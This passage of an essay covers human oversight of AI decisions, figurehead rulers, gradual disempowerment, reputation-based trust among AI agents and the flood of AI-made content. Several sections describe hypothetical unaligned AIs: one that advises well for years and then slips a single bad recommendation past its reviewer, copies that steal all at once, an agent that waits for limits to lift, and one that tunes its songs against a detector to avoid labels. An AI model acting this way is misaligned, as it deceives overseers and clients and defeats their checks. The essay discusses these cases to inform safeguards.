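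That argument depends on reviewers failing, but the evidence from courts is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases. Judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations followed them 70% of the time and made about as many errors as judges who did not see them. (By another account, the trial involved only one judge.) Other studies found that judges often overrule algorithms, and in Virginia the recommendations lost influence over time. The review therefore finds no sign that judges rely on algorithms too much. But overruling often did not help. In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently by using details it lacked, while others did worse, partly because they were too ready to jail people from out of state.

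The best result comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial of 4,681 cases in which social workers decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate. In a randomly chosen share of cases, the workers could consult a risk score from 1 to 20, and they did so at least 73% of the time. Children in the cases where the score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the number of investigations stayed the same. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though they could not legally test this.

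These workers had several advantages over the planning officer. They discussed each case in teams of about five, and they had the caller's current concerns as well as the family history on which the score was based. The tool gave them a score, and they made the decision. An AI that reads the whole file and drafts the decision leaves a lone official with much less to add. The result is good evidence that people can improve on a simple tool when they have information it lacks, but weaker evidence that they can improve on more capable AI.

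How often reviewers overrule a system is a poor measure of whether they improve it. In *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data regulator, asks organisations to keep a log of such cases. Suppose an AI gets 50 decisions in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer overrules it 100 times, correcting 30 mistakes but making 70 correct decisions wrong. The log would make her look vigilant, but wrong decisions would have risen from 50 to 90.

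### Kings who reigned without ruling

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided British government into "dignified" parts, which win the people's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which do the governing. Queen Victoria was a dignified part and the cabinet an efficient one. She kept the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Bagehot approved of this because respect for the Queen made people more willing to obey the cabinet. But the cabinet answered to Parliament and voters could replace it, whereas an AI in the cabinet's position might answer to nobody.

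The Merovingian kings of the Franks eventually lost even their ceremonial role. By the late seventh century the mayor of the palace, originally the manager of the royal household, controlled the army and much of the land. When the king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty. In 751 his son Pepin obtained the pope's approval, took the crown and sent the last Merovingian to a monastery. Einhard described the last kings as helpless men travelling by ox cart, but he served the family that had replaced them and had reason to exaggerate. Around 710, a royal court still ruled against the son of the mayor at the time in a dispute over market tolls.

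In Japan, military rulers called shoguns governed in the emperor's name for most of the period from 1192 to 1868. Emperor Go-Daigo regained power in 1333 because two of the shogunate's generals changed sides, but one of them then turned on him, and he lost power again within three years. In January 1868, leaders from the domains of Satsuma and Choshu announced the return of imperial rule and defeated the shogun's army. Emperor Meiji was 15, and the men who had restored him then made most of the decisions.

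A nominal ruler can sometimes take power back. King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy had gone along with Mussolini for two decades. In July 1943, with the Allies in Sicily, Mussolini's own Grand Council voted against him, and the next day the king dismissed him and had the military police arrest him. The king had advantages that the last Merovingian lacked. People outside Mussolini's control could tell him how badly the war was going, the police would obey him, and a marshal was ready to take over the government.

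A minister who wants to keep the real power of her office needs much the same things: information that does not come from the AI whose advice she is judging, staff who wait for her signature before they act, and another adviser to turn to. Meiji's case suggests that changing advisers is not enough, because the new one may rule in the old one's place. She is safer if she keeps several advisers and remains able to choose among them.

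### Candidates who promised to obey an AI

A few candidates have openly run as figureheads for an AI. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". He promised to vote in Parliament according to policies that an AI drew up from conversations with residents and local people then approved. He came last with 179 votes, or 0.3%. That August in Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller promised to let a chatbot called VIC make his decisions as mayor, and got 327 votes in the primary. Michihito Matsuda had done better in the Japanese city of Tama in 2018, when he promised AI-led policy and came third with 4,013 votes.

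Obscure candidates usually lose, so these totals are weak evidence of what voters would think of a major party that made the same promise. Voters also could not have enforced the promise, because a mayor who had promised to obey an AI could still ignore its decisions. By contrast, voters never get to vote on the planning officer's gradual change.

### What if the state no longer needs people?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that figureheads could become common throughout government. They think states serve their people partly because people vote, but perhaps more because states need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs educated workers builds schools, and one that relies on human police has to limit what it orders them to do, because they may refuse. If AI did this work, governments would lose those reasons to serve people.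 Elections might continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that fund themselves with oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy. But Norwegians had been voting for generations by then, and they kept doing most of the country's work.

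The most forceful reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI is aligned, the leaders of states and AI companies can ask truthful assistants whether they are about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The essay considers it more likely that a small group ends up with nearly all the power. It also argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

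This argument is persuasive for presidents and chief executives, who can choose their advisers and command people to act. It is less reassuring for the planning officer or for voters. A truthful adviser also helps only those who want the truth. One reader in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that an AI may serve people's wish not to question their beliefs, and so leave them no wiser.

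Another dispute is whether aligned AI would help people cooperate. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the original paper imagines towns in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The co-author is not sure whether better diplomats would negotiate peace or race to make threats they cannot withdraw.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out people who fight back. It includes feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that slows it. The criticism seems fair after the votes against data centres in November 2026. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise expects humans to keep the vote and the power to regulate AI. Those powers remain useful only if someone in government can still act on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly treats delegation as permanent disempowerment only when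 people have no realistic way to get their influence back.

### Ways to keep an office real

One way to keep that option open is to require officials to give reasons in their own words. An AI can write those reasons too, so the official has to decide before she sees its advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. Explanations from the AI help mainly when checking its answer is much easier than working it out alone. The planning officer could not spend 40 minutes on every application, but she could decide a randomly chosen one in 20 this way.

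Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the West Point military academy were less likely than members of the public to change their answers after seeing advice. The study did not test whether their training caused the difference.

An office could also plant cases with known errors among the real ones. Rare errors are hard to spot. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. Nobody appears to have tested the method on officials who review AI decisions. It would cost little, as long as the office removed the planted cases before they affected anyone.

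Consulting several AI advisers is useful only if they make different mistakes. If two advisers are each wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in one case in 400. If they share half their mistakes, both will be wrong in about one case in 40, and the official will see them agree. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two AIs argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without AI help. This supports the idea of a rival adviser, but the questions in the study had right answers, which many political questions lack.

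Periods without AI have the least direct evidence to support them. Aviation regulators encourage pilots to fly by hand so that they keep the skill, and evidence from the Polish clinics suggests that doctors may need something similar. Sahoo goes further, proposing to permanently reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, but supports this only with a simulation. A planning office that switched off its AI for one week in every quarter would work more slowly for about 8% of the year, but it would find out whether its staff could still do the job without AI.

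Green would require the agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and win public approval before using an algorithm. An honest AI that accepts oversight could help by holding back its advice until the official had decided, telling her that she had agreed with its last 400 recommendations, and pointing out the cases where it was least sure. An unaligned AI could give excellent advice for years and save its one bad recommendation for an important decision, such as who controls the power grid. Testing an official with planted errors would not reliably show whether she could catch that recommendation, because the AI would have written it to get past her.

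## Trust built through repeated dealings

The planning officer relies on her AI partly because it has been right so often before. People rely on one another in much the same way when they lend money, form alliances, share secrets or do favours that nobody will return for years. In each of these dealings, one party acts first and may lose a lot if the other breaks the commitment. A banker whom everyone trusts can do things that a richer stranger can't, such as raise a loan in a day or hear about a rival's plans over lunch.

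### When keeping faith pays

Suppose a merchant has an agent abroad who earns £100 a year from the work and could run off with £500 of goods. Each year there is a 90% chance that the business will continue for another year. Future dealings are then worth £900 to the agent, so he would be foolish to steal. If the chance falls to 80%, they are worth only £400 and he takes the goods. In general, keeping faith pays if

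B < v·p/(1 − p)

where B is the gain from one betrayal, v is what the relationship earns in a year, and p is the chance that it continues from one year to the next.

The merchant can buy some honesty by paying more. If the relationship has an 80% chance of continuing each year, £150 a year makes future dealings worth £600 to the agent, who stays loyal. A rich stranger has a harder time buying other people's trust in him. Paying them to trust him doesn't help, because he would still gain as much from betraying them. He can hand over a £500 deposit that he forfeits if he cheats, but then both sides need someone to hold the money and decide who broke the promise. Deposits work fairly well for goods and loans but badly for secrets, because the victim of a leak often can't prove who talked.

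### The Maghribi traders

Gossip can make people trustworthy when a single relationship would not. Suppose an agent has a chance to steal £500 from a merchant. If their future dealings are worth only £400 to him, he gains by stealing. But if the merchant would tell two others whose business is worth as much to the agent, and all three would then drop him, he would lose £1,200.

The economic historian Avner Greif thinks that trust built through repeated dealings kept trade going among the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They needed agents in distant ports but could hardly supervise them. Greif (1993) argues in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders formed a coalition and shared information about agents, so an agent who cheated one member risked losing the business of all of them. His earlier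 article, *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, drew its evidence from the geniza, a store of old documents in Cairo.

One of the letters, described in Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, shows how fast bad news could travel. Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, had asked an associate in Egypt to pay two of his creditors. The associate didn't, and the creditors wrote to people all around the Mediterranean. Sumhun complained that "my reputation is being ruined", apparently because the associate hadn't paid.

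*Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) challenges Greif's account. It accepts that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, but says that this web had no clear membership and that the traders also used the courts, much as European merchants did. In his reply, *The Maghribi traders*, Greif says he had always noted their use of courts, and rejects the critics' other claims. He counts thousands of relationships between merchants and agents in the documents, but fewer than six court papers that might concern a dispute between a merchant and an agent. This is good evidence that lawsuits were rare, but weaker evidence that courts didn't matter, because an agent who fears a lawsuit may behave well enough to avoid one.

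Greif's theory is also less convincing if replacing an agent is costly. A merchant in Cairo whose agent has always served him well may not want to dismiss him for cheating someone in Sicily. If every merchant reasons like this, the agent can cheat one of them without losing the others' business.

The dispute matters for AI because an AI without legal personhood can't be sued. If Greif is right, it could still do business on its reputation alone, but if his critics are right, it may need the backing of a person or company that can be sued.

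### The Medici

The legal scholar Bernstein, in *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, suggests viewing the Maghribi coalition as clusters of merchants joined by bridges. In fifteenth-century Florence, one family became powerful by being the bridge between groups.

Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, studied marriages, business partnerships, loans and other ties among 92 leading Florentine families. The Medici married into old, distinguished families from other parts of the city. They did business with "new men", whose families had only recently become eligible for office and mostly lived nearby. The two groups looked down on each other and seldom met, so they could deal with each other and with the rest of the elite only through the Medici. Of the families that depended on the Medici in this way, 93% actively joined the Medici party. Among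 the other families that took sides, 82% joined the opposing oligarchs.

The oligarchs had far more ties to one another, but this made them slower to act. In September 1434, while Cosimo de' Medici was in exile in Venice, their leader Rinaldo Albizzi told his supporters to bring their troops to a square and seize the government. Only some came, and they consulted one another while Albizzi tried to fetch more and men drifted away. The Medici supporters turned out at once to defend the city hall, and Cosimo came home in triumph.

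The Medici party was no richer than its oligarch opponents. The median family on each side had about 21,000 florins, and four of the six families with more than 100,000 were oligarchs. Cosimo also rarely held office, heading the government for only three two-month terms. He typically ended a meeting with little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that." Because nobody knew what he wanted, supporters with opposite interests could each believe he was on their side, which made his influence unusually flexible.

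Other researchers have questioned how much the network explains. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset, 2021) compares a simplified version, with 16 families and 20 marriage ties, with 1,000 random networks in which each family has the same number of ties but random partners. The Medici were about as central in the random networks as in the real one, so their centrality may simply reflect having more marriages than any other family. This counts against the idea that they chose their in-laws unusually well. But the comparison leaves out business ties and most of the families, so it doesn't test whether the Medici's supporters depended on the Medici.

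*Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) attributes the Medici's rise to power mainly to money. Wars in the 1420s emptied Florence's treasury, and the Medici became the republic's largest lender. Cosimo used the family's money to build a network of people who owed him loans and favours. Florence filled its offices partly by lottery, and once the Medici were in control they manipulated the draw while leaving the rules formally unchanged. Their allies then got more offices, and higher interest when they lent to the state. In 1494 the bank failed and the family went into exile.

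The two accounts fit together fairly well. The Medici could not have built their network without the bank, but their opponents were at least as rich and still lost. (Wallnig (2025), in *Is There a Reception of Algorithm-Based Research in Traditional Historical Scholarship?*, says that historians of Florence have largely ignored the network study rather than refuted it.) Office could also produce trust. Padgett and McLean (2011), in *Economic Credit in Renaissance Florence*, argue that election to office publicly certified a man's honour and so helped him get credit.

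### One record for a million copies

An AI model can run as a million copies, and customers may treat them all as one agent with one track record. Suppose the model manages a million accounts, could steal £500 from each, and expects £400 of future business from each. A copy that robs one customer gains £500. If there is even a one in 1,000 chance that the theft becomes known and all the customers leave, the expected loss is £400,000. The shared record works like a very large Maghribi coalition and gives the model a strong reason not to cheat anyone.

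But if all the copies steal at the same moment, they gain £500 million and lose £400 million of future business. A shared record therefore discourages isolated thefts but not a simultaneous one. A million human agents would find it hard to plan such a betrayal, because any one of them might warn the victims.

An honest model can also lose everyone's trust at once. If one copy pays a forged invoice, other customers have good reason to worry, because their own copies probably have the same weakness. They would be wrong to leave if the copy paid only because it followed one user's strange instructions, but they may not know whether that was the cause.

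### New names and old names

A cheat who can come back under a new name has less to lose. Suppose the agent with £900 of future business, who could steal £500, can recover £600 of that business under a new name. Betrayal then costs him only £300, so he steals.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem for AI agents, which can be much easier to abandon and recreate than a registered company. It treats reputation as a kind of capital because reputation attracts future business. But a better reputation also makes betrayal more tempting, since the agent handles more of other people's money. In the example, a £250 deposit would raise the cost of stealing to £550 and keep the agent honest. However, the deposit ties up money that an honest agent could have used, and a rich agent can afford it more easily than a poor one. Money can therefore buy a partial substitute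 for trust, which helps humans as long as they have most of the money.

The reverse problem arises when a developer puts a new model behind a familiar name. The name may have a spotless two-year record, but that record is little evidence of how a model released last week will behave. Brennan and Pettit noticed a similar problem when one company buys another's brand. A register could tie each record to an exact version of a model, but then every update would start with no reputation, even one that fixed a dangerous fault.

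### Whether AI agents can check one another

One AI might be able to copy another and watch how the copy behaves in 10,000 simulated deals, which a merchant could not do with his agent. If the other AI cheats in one deal out of 1,000, this test will almost certainly reveal it. The AI running the test also has to verify that the model it tested is the one it will deal with, and that this model can't tell a test from a real opportunity to cheat.

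Present AI systems are some way from building trust through repeated dealings. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) observes that most AI agents keep no memory of how others behaved. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) warns that one party can create many identities, and that there is still no systematic way to link an agent's code to a responsible user. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that agents carry signed credentials from others that have dealt with them, with each credential covering a particular kind of work.

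Chard, Ellerm and colleagues have built Cairn, a platform closer to the Maghribis' letters (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). Agents can look up a tool or service's ratings before using it and add their own afterwards, with evidence. Older ratings count for less, which would help a little when the model behind a name changes. Chard and colleagues tested Cairn in simulations with raters that lied or colluded.

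Too little trust can also do harm. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a game where they chose between relying on a teammate and spending part of a limited budget to check its work. The researchers scripted the teammate's behaviour to vary how reliable it was. In all the difficult scenarios, the model that formed trust fastest and committed to its decisions won, and the one that never formed trust lost. The penalty for indecision caused 99% of the losing model's deaths in the game, and misplaced trust caused almost none. A game with a smaller penalty for delay, or a more treacherous teammate, might have rewarded caution.

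### How people treat AI in a negotiation

People offer worse terms to a partner they believe to be an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 Americans, in groups of three, bargained over how to divide 12 points worth money. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. Each group stayed together for ten rounds. All the players were human, but the screen presented some of them to the others as AI.

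In groups that included both, players presented as AI earned about 18% less than players presented as human. The others left them out of the deal slightly more often (in 16.5% of rounds, against 11.8%), but most of the gap came from their smaller shares when they were included. When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made little difference, so someone who sends an AI to negotiate may get a worse deal.

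The gap also showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds, even though the "AI" players were people and behaved like people. That is discouraging for the idea that an AI could earn trust through good behaviour. But each round lasted two minutes at most, and business partners may take years to change their minds about each other.

Much less is known about whether people will let AI agents hold their money or keep their secrets. The technology for handling money exists. Gatta and colleagues describe x402, a payment system launched in May 2025 that lets software buy data and computing power by itself, and a 2026 proposal for holding an agent's fee until someone has judged its work. Andon Market, the shop run by an AI agent, is still an experiment. Telling an agent a secret raises a further difficulty, because whoever stores the conversation may be able to read it.

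### Honest until it pays to cheat

An honest AI has some disadvantages in building trust. It has to say that it is an AI, and may get worse terms than a rival that passes for human. If it accepts human oversight, it can't promise to keep a secret from its overseers, so an ally with something to hide may prefer a less scrupulous partner. It could decline to discuss its aims, but it couldn't let two hostile groups each believe that it was on their side, as Cosimo did. An unaligned AI that negotiated for a city's banks, builders and officials could do that, and would become very powerful if its clients stopped talking to one another directly.

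In most other dealings, honest AIs are at no disadvantage while trust is growing. An unaligned AI has to deliver goods and repay loans just as an honest one does, and with 1% of the resources it can do this for only a small share of customers. The danger comes later, when an agent is trusted with much more. Suppose half of all AI agents are honest and the other half will steal as soon as they control £1 million. After an agent has made 1,000 correct payments of £100, the chance that it is honest is still 50%, because both kinds would have made every payment. A long record is good evidence of competence, but it can't show what an agent will do when the stakes are far higher.

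*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests limiting how much a low-trust agent may spend and letting agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. This makes sense for agents that might be careless, but it frees an agent that is waiting to steal from the limit just when stealing becomes worthwhile. A permanent limit would be safer, but it has to apply to all copies of a model together. A model with ten million accounts and a limit of £100 on each could still take £1 billion in an afternoon.

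## Public attention and the flood of AI-made content

People have to notice someone before they can trust, hire or vote for them. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes his essay's best-known line: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon compared information to a neighbour's rabbits and attention to the lettuce they eat, which soon runs short when there are plenty of rabbits.

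AI increases the amount of information but not the time people have for it. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate that specialised services will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026, using about 100 watt-hours each. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one video costs 1.5 cents, but getting a thousand strangers to watch the video is much harder than generating it.

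### How a few items get most of the views

Nobody can look through billions of videos, so platforms rank them and viewers mostly see what comes near the top. In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting distribution of views on YouTube by trying random video addresses until they had a representative sample. A video with 150 views has more than about two-thirds of YouTube videos, and one with a few thousand is in the top tenth.

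People are also drawn to what is already popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the hits became bigger, and different groups ended up with different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise much of a song's success was due to luck.

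AI-made content can make up a large share of uploads but get a small share of the audience. Suppose a music service receives 1,000 new songs in a day, half of them made by AI. Ten become hits with 100,000 plays each, and the other 990 get 100 plays each. If humans made all ten hits, the AI songs get 50,000 of about 1.1 million plays, or 4.5%. If AI made one of the ten, the AI share would triple to nearly 14%.

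### How much AI makes and how much people see

Estimates of how much of the web AI has written depend on how researchers count. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. They used two detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages collected since 2019, and corrected for both false alarms and misses. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI on 10% of English pages in July. They used one of the same detectors, which flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, but did not correct for the AI text it misses. That may explain part of the difference. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, they found signs of AI on more than a third.

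The difference between how much AI content is published and how much people see is clearer for new articles. According to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, 49.9% of the English articles published in the first quarter of 2026 were written mainly by AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Graphite, which advises companies on how to appear in search results, averaged the results of three AI detectors. The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed 2% or less of the AI articles in a test.

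But only 14% of the articles in Google's results in June 2025 were AI-generated, and only 7% of those in first place, according to Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* AI articles also made up 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. The study's detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. If its error rates were the same on Google's results, the true shares were closer to 10% overall and 3% in first place. Part of the gap exists because Google also shows articles that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Graphite did not measure how many people read the articles.

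The gap is wider in music. Wendel reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-made songs a day, more than half of all deliveries on the busiest days. These songs get only 1–3% of plays. Up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, and Deezer thinks most people who upload AI songs are after royalties from fake listening. If 85% is the right figure, genuine plays of AI songs make up 0.15–0.45% of all plays.

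Deezer's *Detect AI music* gives a false positive rate below 0.01% for its detector. The detector can still miss AI songs, because in 2025 it recognised only the output of certain music generators, according to Michigan Public (2025). Deezer says it has since improved at recognising others. AI songs' low share of plays also partly reflects Deezer's own rules. Deezer keeps AI songs out of its recommendations, and in July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI songs with fake plays and those that nobody had played for six months, as PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports.

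Many listeners have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of surveyed streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-made songs. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% had at least one, though a playlist may contain hundreds of songs.

For video, there is better evidence about feeds than about uploads. In May 2026 the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as "AI slop", meaning careless AI content made in bulk to collect views. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* compares this with 104 of the first 500 (21%) on a new YouTube account. Kapwing's staff judged the videos by eye and gave no error rate. The results come from one account on each platform, and they show what a platform offers a user with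 no viewing history, which may differ from what people choose to watch. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* points out that only Google knows whether YouTube's ranking favours such videos or people upload a great many of them.

### What money buys

Money reliably buys exposure, but each extra dollar buys less. *How Well Does Advertising Work?* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) combined 751 estimates and found that 1% more advertising raised a brand's sales by about 0.12% in the short term. At that rate, doubling advertising raises sales by about 9%.

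Lasting interest is harder to buy. Quibi, a service for short shows on phones, raised $1.75 billion and advertised during the Super Bowl, but closed in December 2020, eight months after launch. OpenAI had plenty of money and compute when it closed Sora, its app for making and watching AI videos, in 2026. Sora's closure is weaker evidence, because the cost of generating the videos may have mattered more than any loss of interest.

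In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested false popularity in a music experiment with 12,207 participants. Partway through, they reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs looked the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs eventually regained their popularity, and people downloaded less music overall. Buying prominence may therefore be good value for quite a while, especially for something of average quality, and faking the numbers can be a cheaper way to get it.

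### Campaign advertisements made with AI

AI makes political advertisements cheaper to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to show them. In October 2025, as the campaign for the 2026 midterms began, Senate Republicans' campaign committee published a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In the video he repeats "every day gets better for us", which the real Schumer had said to a reporter during that month's government shutdown, but not on camera. A small label in the corner disclosed the use of AI, but a viewer who missed it could easily have mistaken the video for real footage.

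No federal law required the label. The Federal Election Commission had decided in 2024 not to write special rules for AI, which left disclosure to the states and the platforms. By the end of 2025 more than half the states had laws on deceptive AI in elections, but a federal judge had struck down one of California's on free-speech grounds.

Campaigns also have a reason to leave labels off. Brennen and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates*, showed people advertisements for invented candidates. Labels disclosing the use of AI lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who ran the advertisement, particularly if it attacked an opponent. As with undisclosed chatbots, a dishonest campaign would face this reaction only if someone exposed it.

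### Who decides what people see

A platform can take away most of an AI's audience by changing how it ranks content, no matter how much the AI's owner would pay to keep that audience. By August 2026, Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI songs out of its recommendations, and it plans to let users hide such songs from their search results too by the end of the year. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to fight slop in 2026 but also to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). YouTube will decide which AI content counts as slop. Governments can also set rules, and China has required visible labels on AI-made content since September 2025.

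AI assistants are starting to do some of this choosing. Simon argued that a new information system saves people attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an experiment on a news site, readers whose searches brought up AI answers opened articles totaling 6.8% more text than other readers did, and also got an average of 126 words of AI answers. By Simon's test, the assistant used up attention instead of saving it, though readers may have been glad of the extra news. It also spread their attention over a wider range of stories.

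AI assistants could narrow what people see if they draw on one another's output. Graphite ran a simulation in which AI models answered questions such as which restaurant in San Francisco is best, then used articles based on those answers as sources for the next round. The recommendations became more and more alike. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) notes that the simulation does not prove this is happening in real searches, and that Graphite has a stake in the subject. Companies are already trying to influence assistants by publishing rankings that favour their own products and paying Reddit users to mention them.

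Money can therefore buy some influence over an assistant's answers, at least until its developer notices. But whoever controls the assistant has more power than any of these companies. An unaligned AI that answered most people's questions about the news would not need to attract readers to its own articles, because it could choose which articles by others people saw.

### Familiar names or endless new content

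A flood of AI-made content could make established human artists and newspapers more valuable, because people who can't check every song or article may fall back on names they already know. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the most central websites, which include Harvard and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, such as those of small businesses. The gap hardly changed when they accounted for language, page length and type of site. The best-connected sites therefore still publish mostly human writing, but this does not show that readers prefer it.

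In Deezer's 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users said they wanted to filter out fully AI-made music. But in a blind test the year before, 97% of participants could not tell it from human music. Listeners may care more about whether a human made the music than about any difference they can hear.

The opposite view is that AI will win viewing time because it can make whatever each viewer wants, but the slop-only channels counted in one study have drawn few views by YouTube's standards. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI Slop Problem and How Marketers Can Compete* cites that study, in which Kapwing looked at 15,000 trending channels and found 278 that published nothing but slop. By October 2025 those 278 had 63 billion views in total and earned an estimated $117 million a year from advertising. YouTube said in 2025 that its Shorts alone got about 200 billion views a day, so Shorts gets the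 channels' lifetime total in about eight hours.

The Decoder mentions a *Guardian* analysis in which nearly one in ten of the world's fastest-growing YouTube channels posted only AI content. But these channels show the same videos to everyone, so they provide little evidence about content made for a single viewer. In the persuasion experiments, using personal information about the listener hardly increased persuasion. Entertainment may work differently, particularly if viewers grow attached to an AI character.

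AI content seems to do best when a feed chooses what people watch, and well-known people seem safest from its competition when audiences look for someone in particular. Kapwing classed 57% of the videos it checked in TikTok's children's category as slop, compared with 1.3% in fashion. Small children rarely search for a creator by name, while people interested in fashion often follow particular designers and models.

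### Whether a label costs an honest AI its audience

An honest AI has to say when it made a piece of content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested the effect of AI labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and the UK. Participants rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Labeling a headline as false had an effect about three times as large.

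Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found no such penalty in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy and told some of them that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the argument persuaded them or whether they would share it. A full argument gives readers much more to judge besides its source than a headline does.

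Evidence on video is thinner. *PaperTok* (2026) reports that 36% of viewers said they trusted short science videos less after learning that AI had made them, while 55% said it made no difference. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people. Where they looked depended more on whether they thought a video was AI-made than on whether it was. The researchers suggest that knowing a video might be AI-made can lead people to search it for flaws. A label might therefore keep viewers' attention but reduce their enjoyment.

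These experiments did not measure how long people keep watching in an ordinary feed, where the platform's response to a label may matter more than the viewer's. Suppose a song gets 1,000 plays if the platform recommends it and 100 if it doesn't, and the platform recommends every song except those it knows are AI-made. An honest AI that labels its song gets 100 plays. If the platform's detector misses 2% of unlabelled AI songs, a dishonest AI gets 118 plays on average, only 18 more than the honest one. If the detector misses half, the dishonest AI averages 550. An unaligned AI that can test its songs against the detector before releasing them could raise the miss rate.

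## AI characters with followers and fans

Some AI characters now have devoted fans who search for them by name, buy tickets and complain if someone cancels a show. Like a singer with such fans, these characters depend less on a platform's recommendations.

### From television hosts to chatbots

In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how television hosts talked to the camera as if to a friend, and how viewers came to feel that they knew the host. A parasocial tie is a follower's one-sided bond of this kind with a public figure or character. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a news anchor on the screen, trusts the anchor's account more than a stranger's, and may grieve when the anchor retires. Horton and Wohl relied on observation rather than experiments.

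Unlike a television anchor, a chatbot answers every message. A human star could not do this, because giving a million fans five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or more than nine years without a break. The user and the chatbot therefore respond to each other, but the relationship is still unequal. The user may have one companion, while the model behind it talks to millions of people. The company that runs the chatbot can usually read the conversations and change the character overnight.

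### Who decides what the character says

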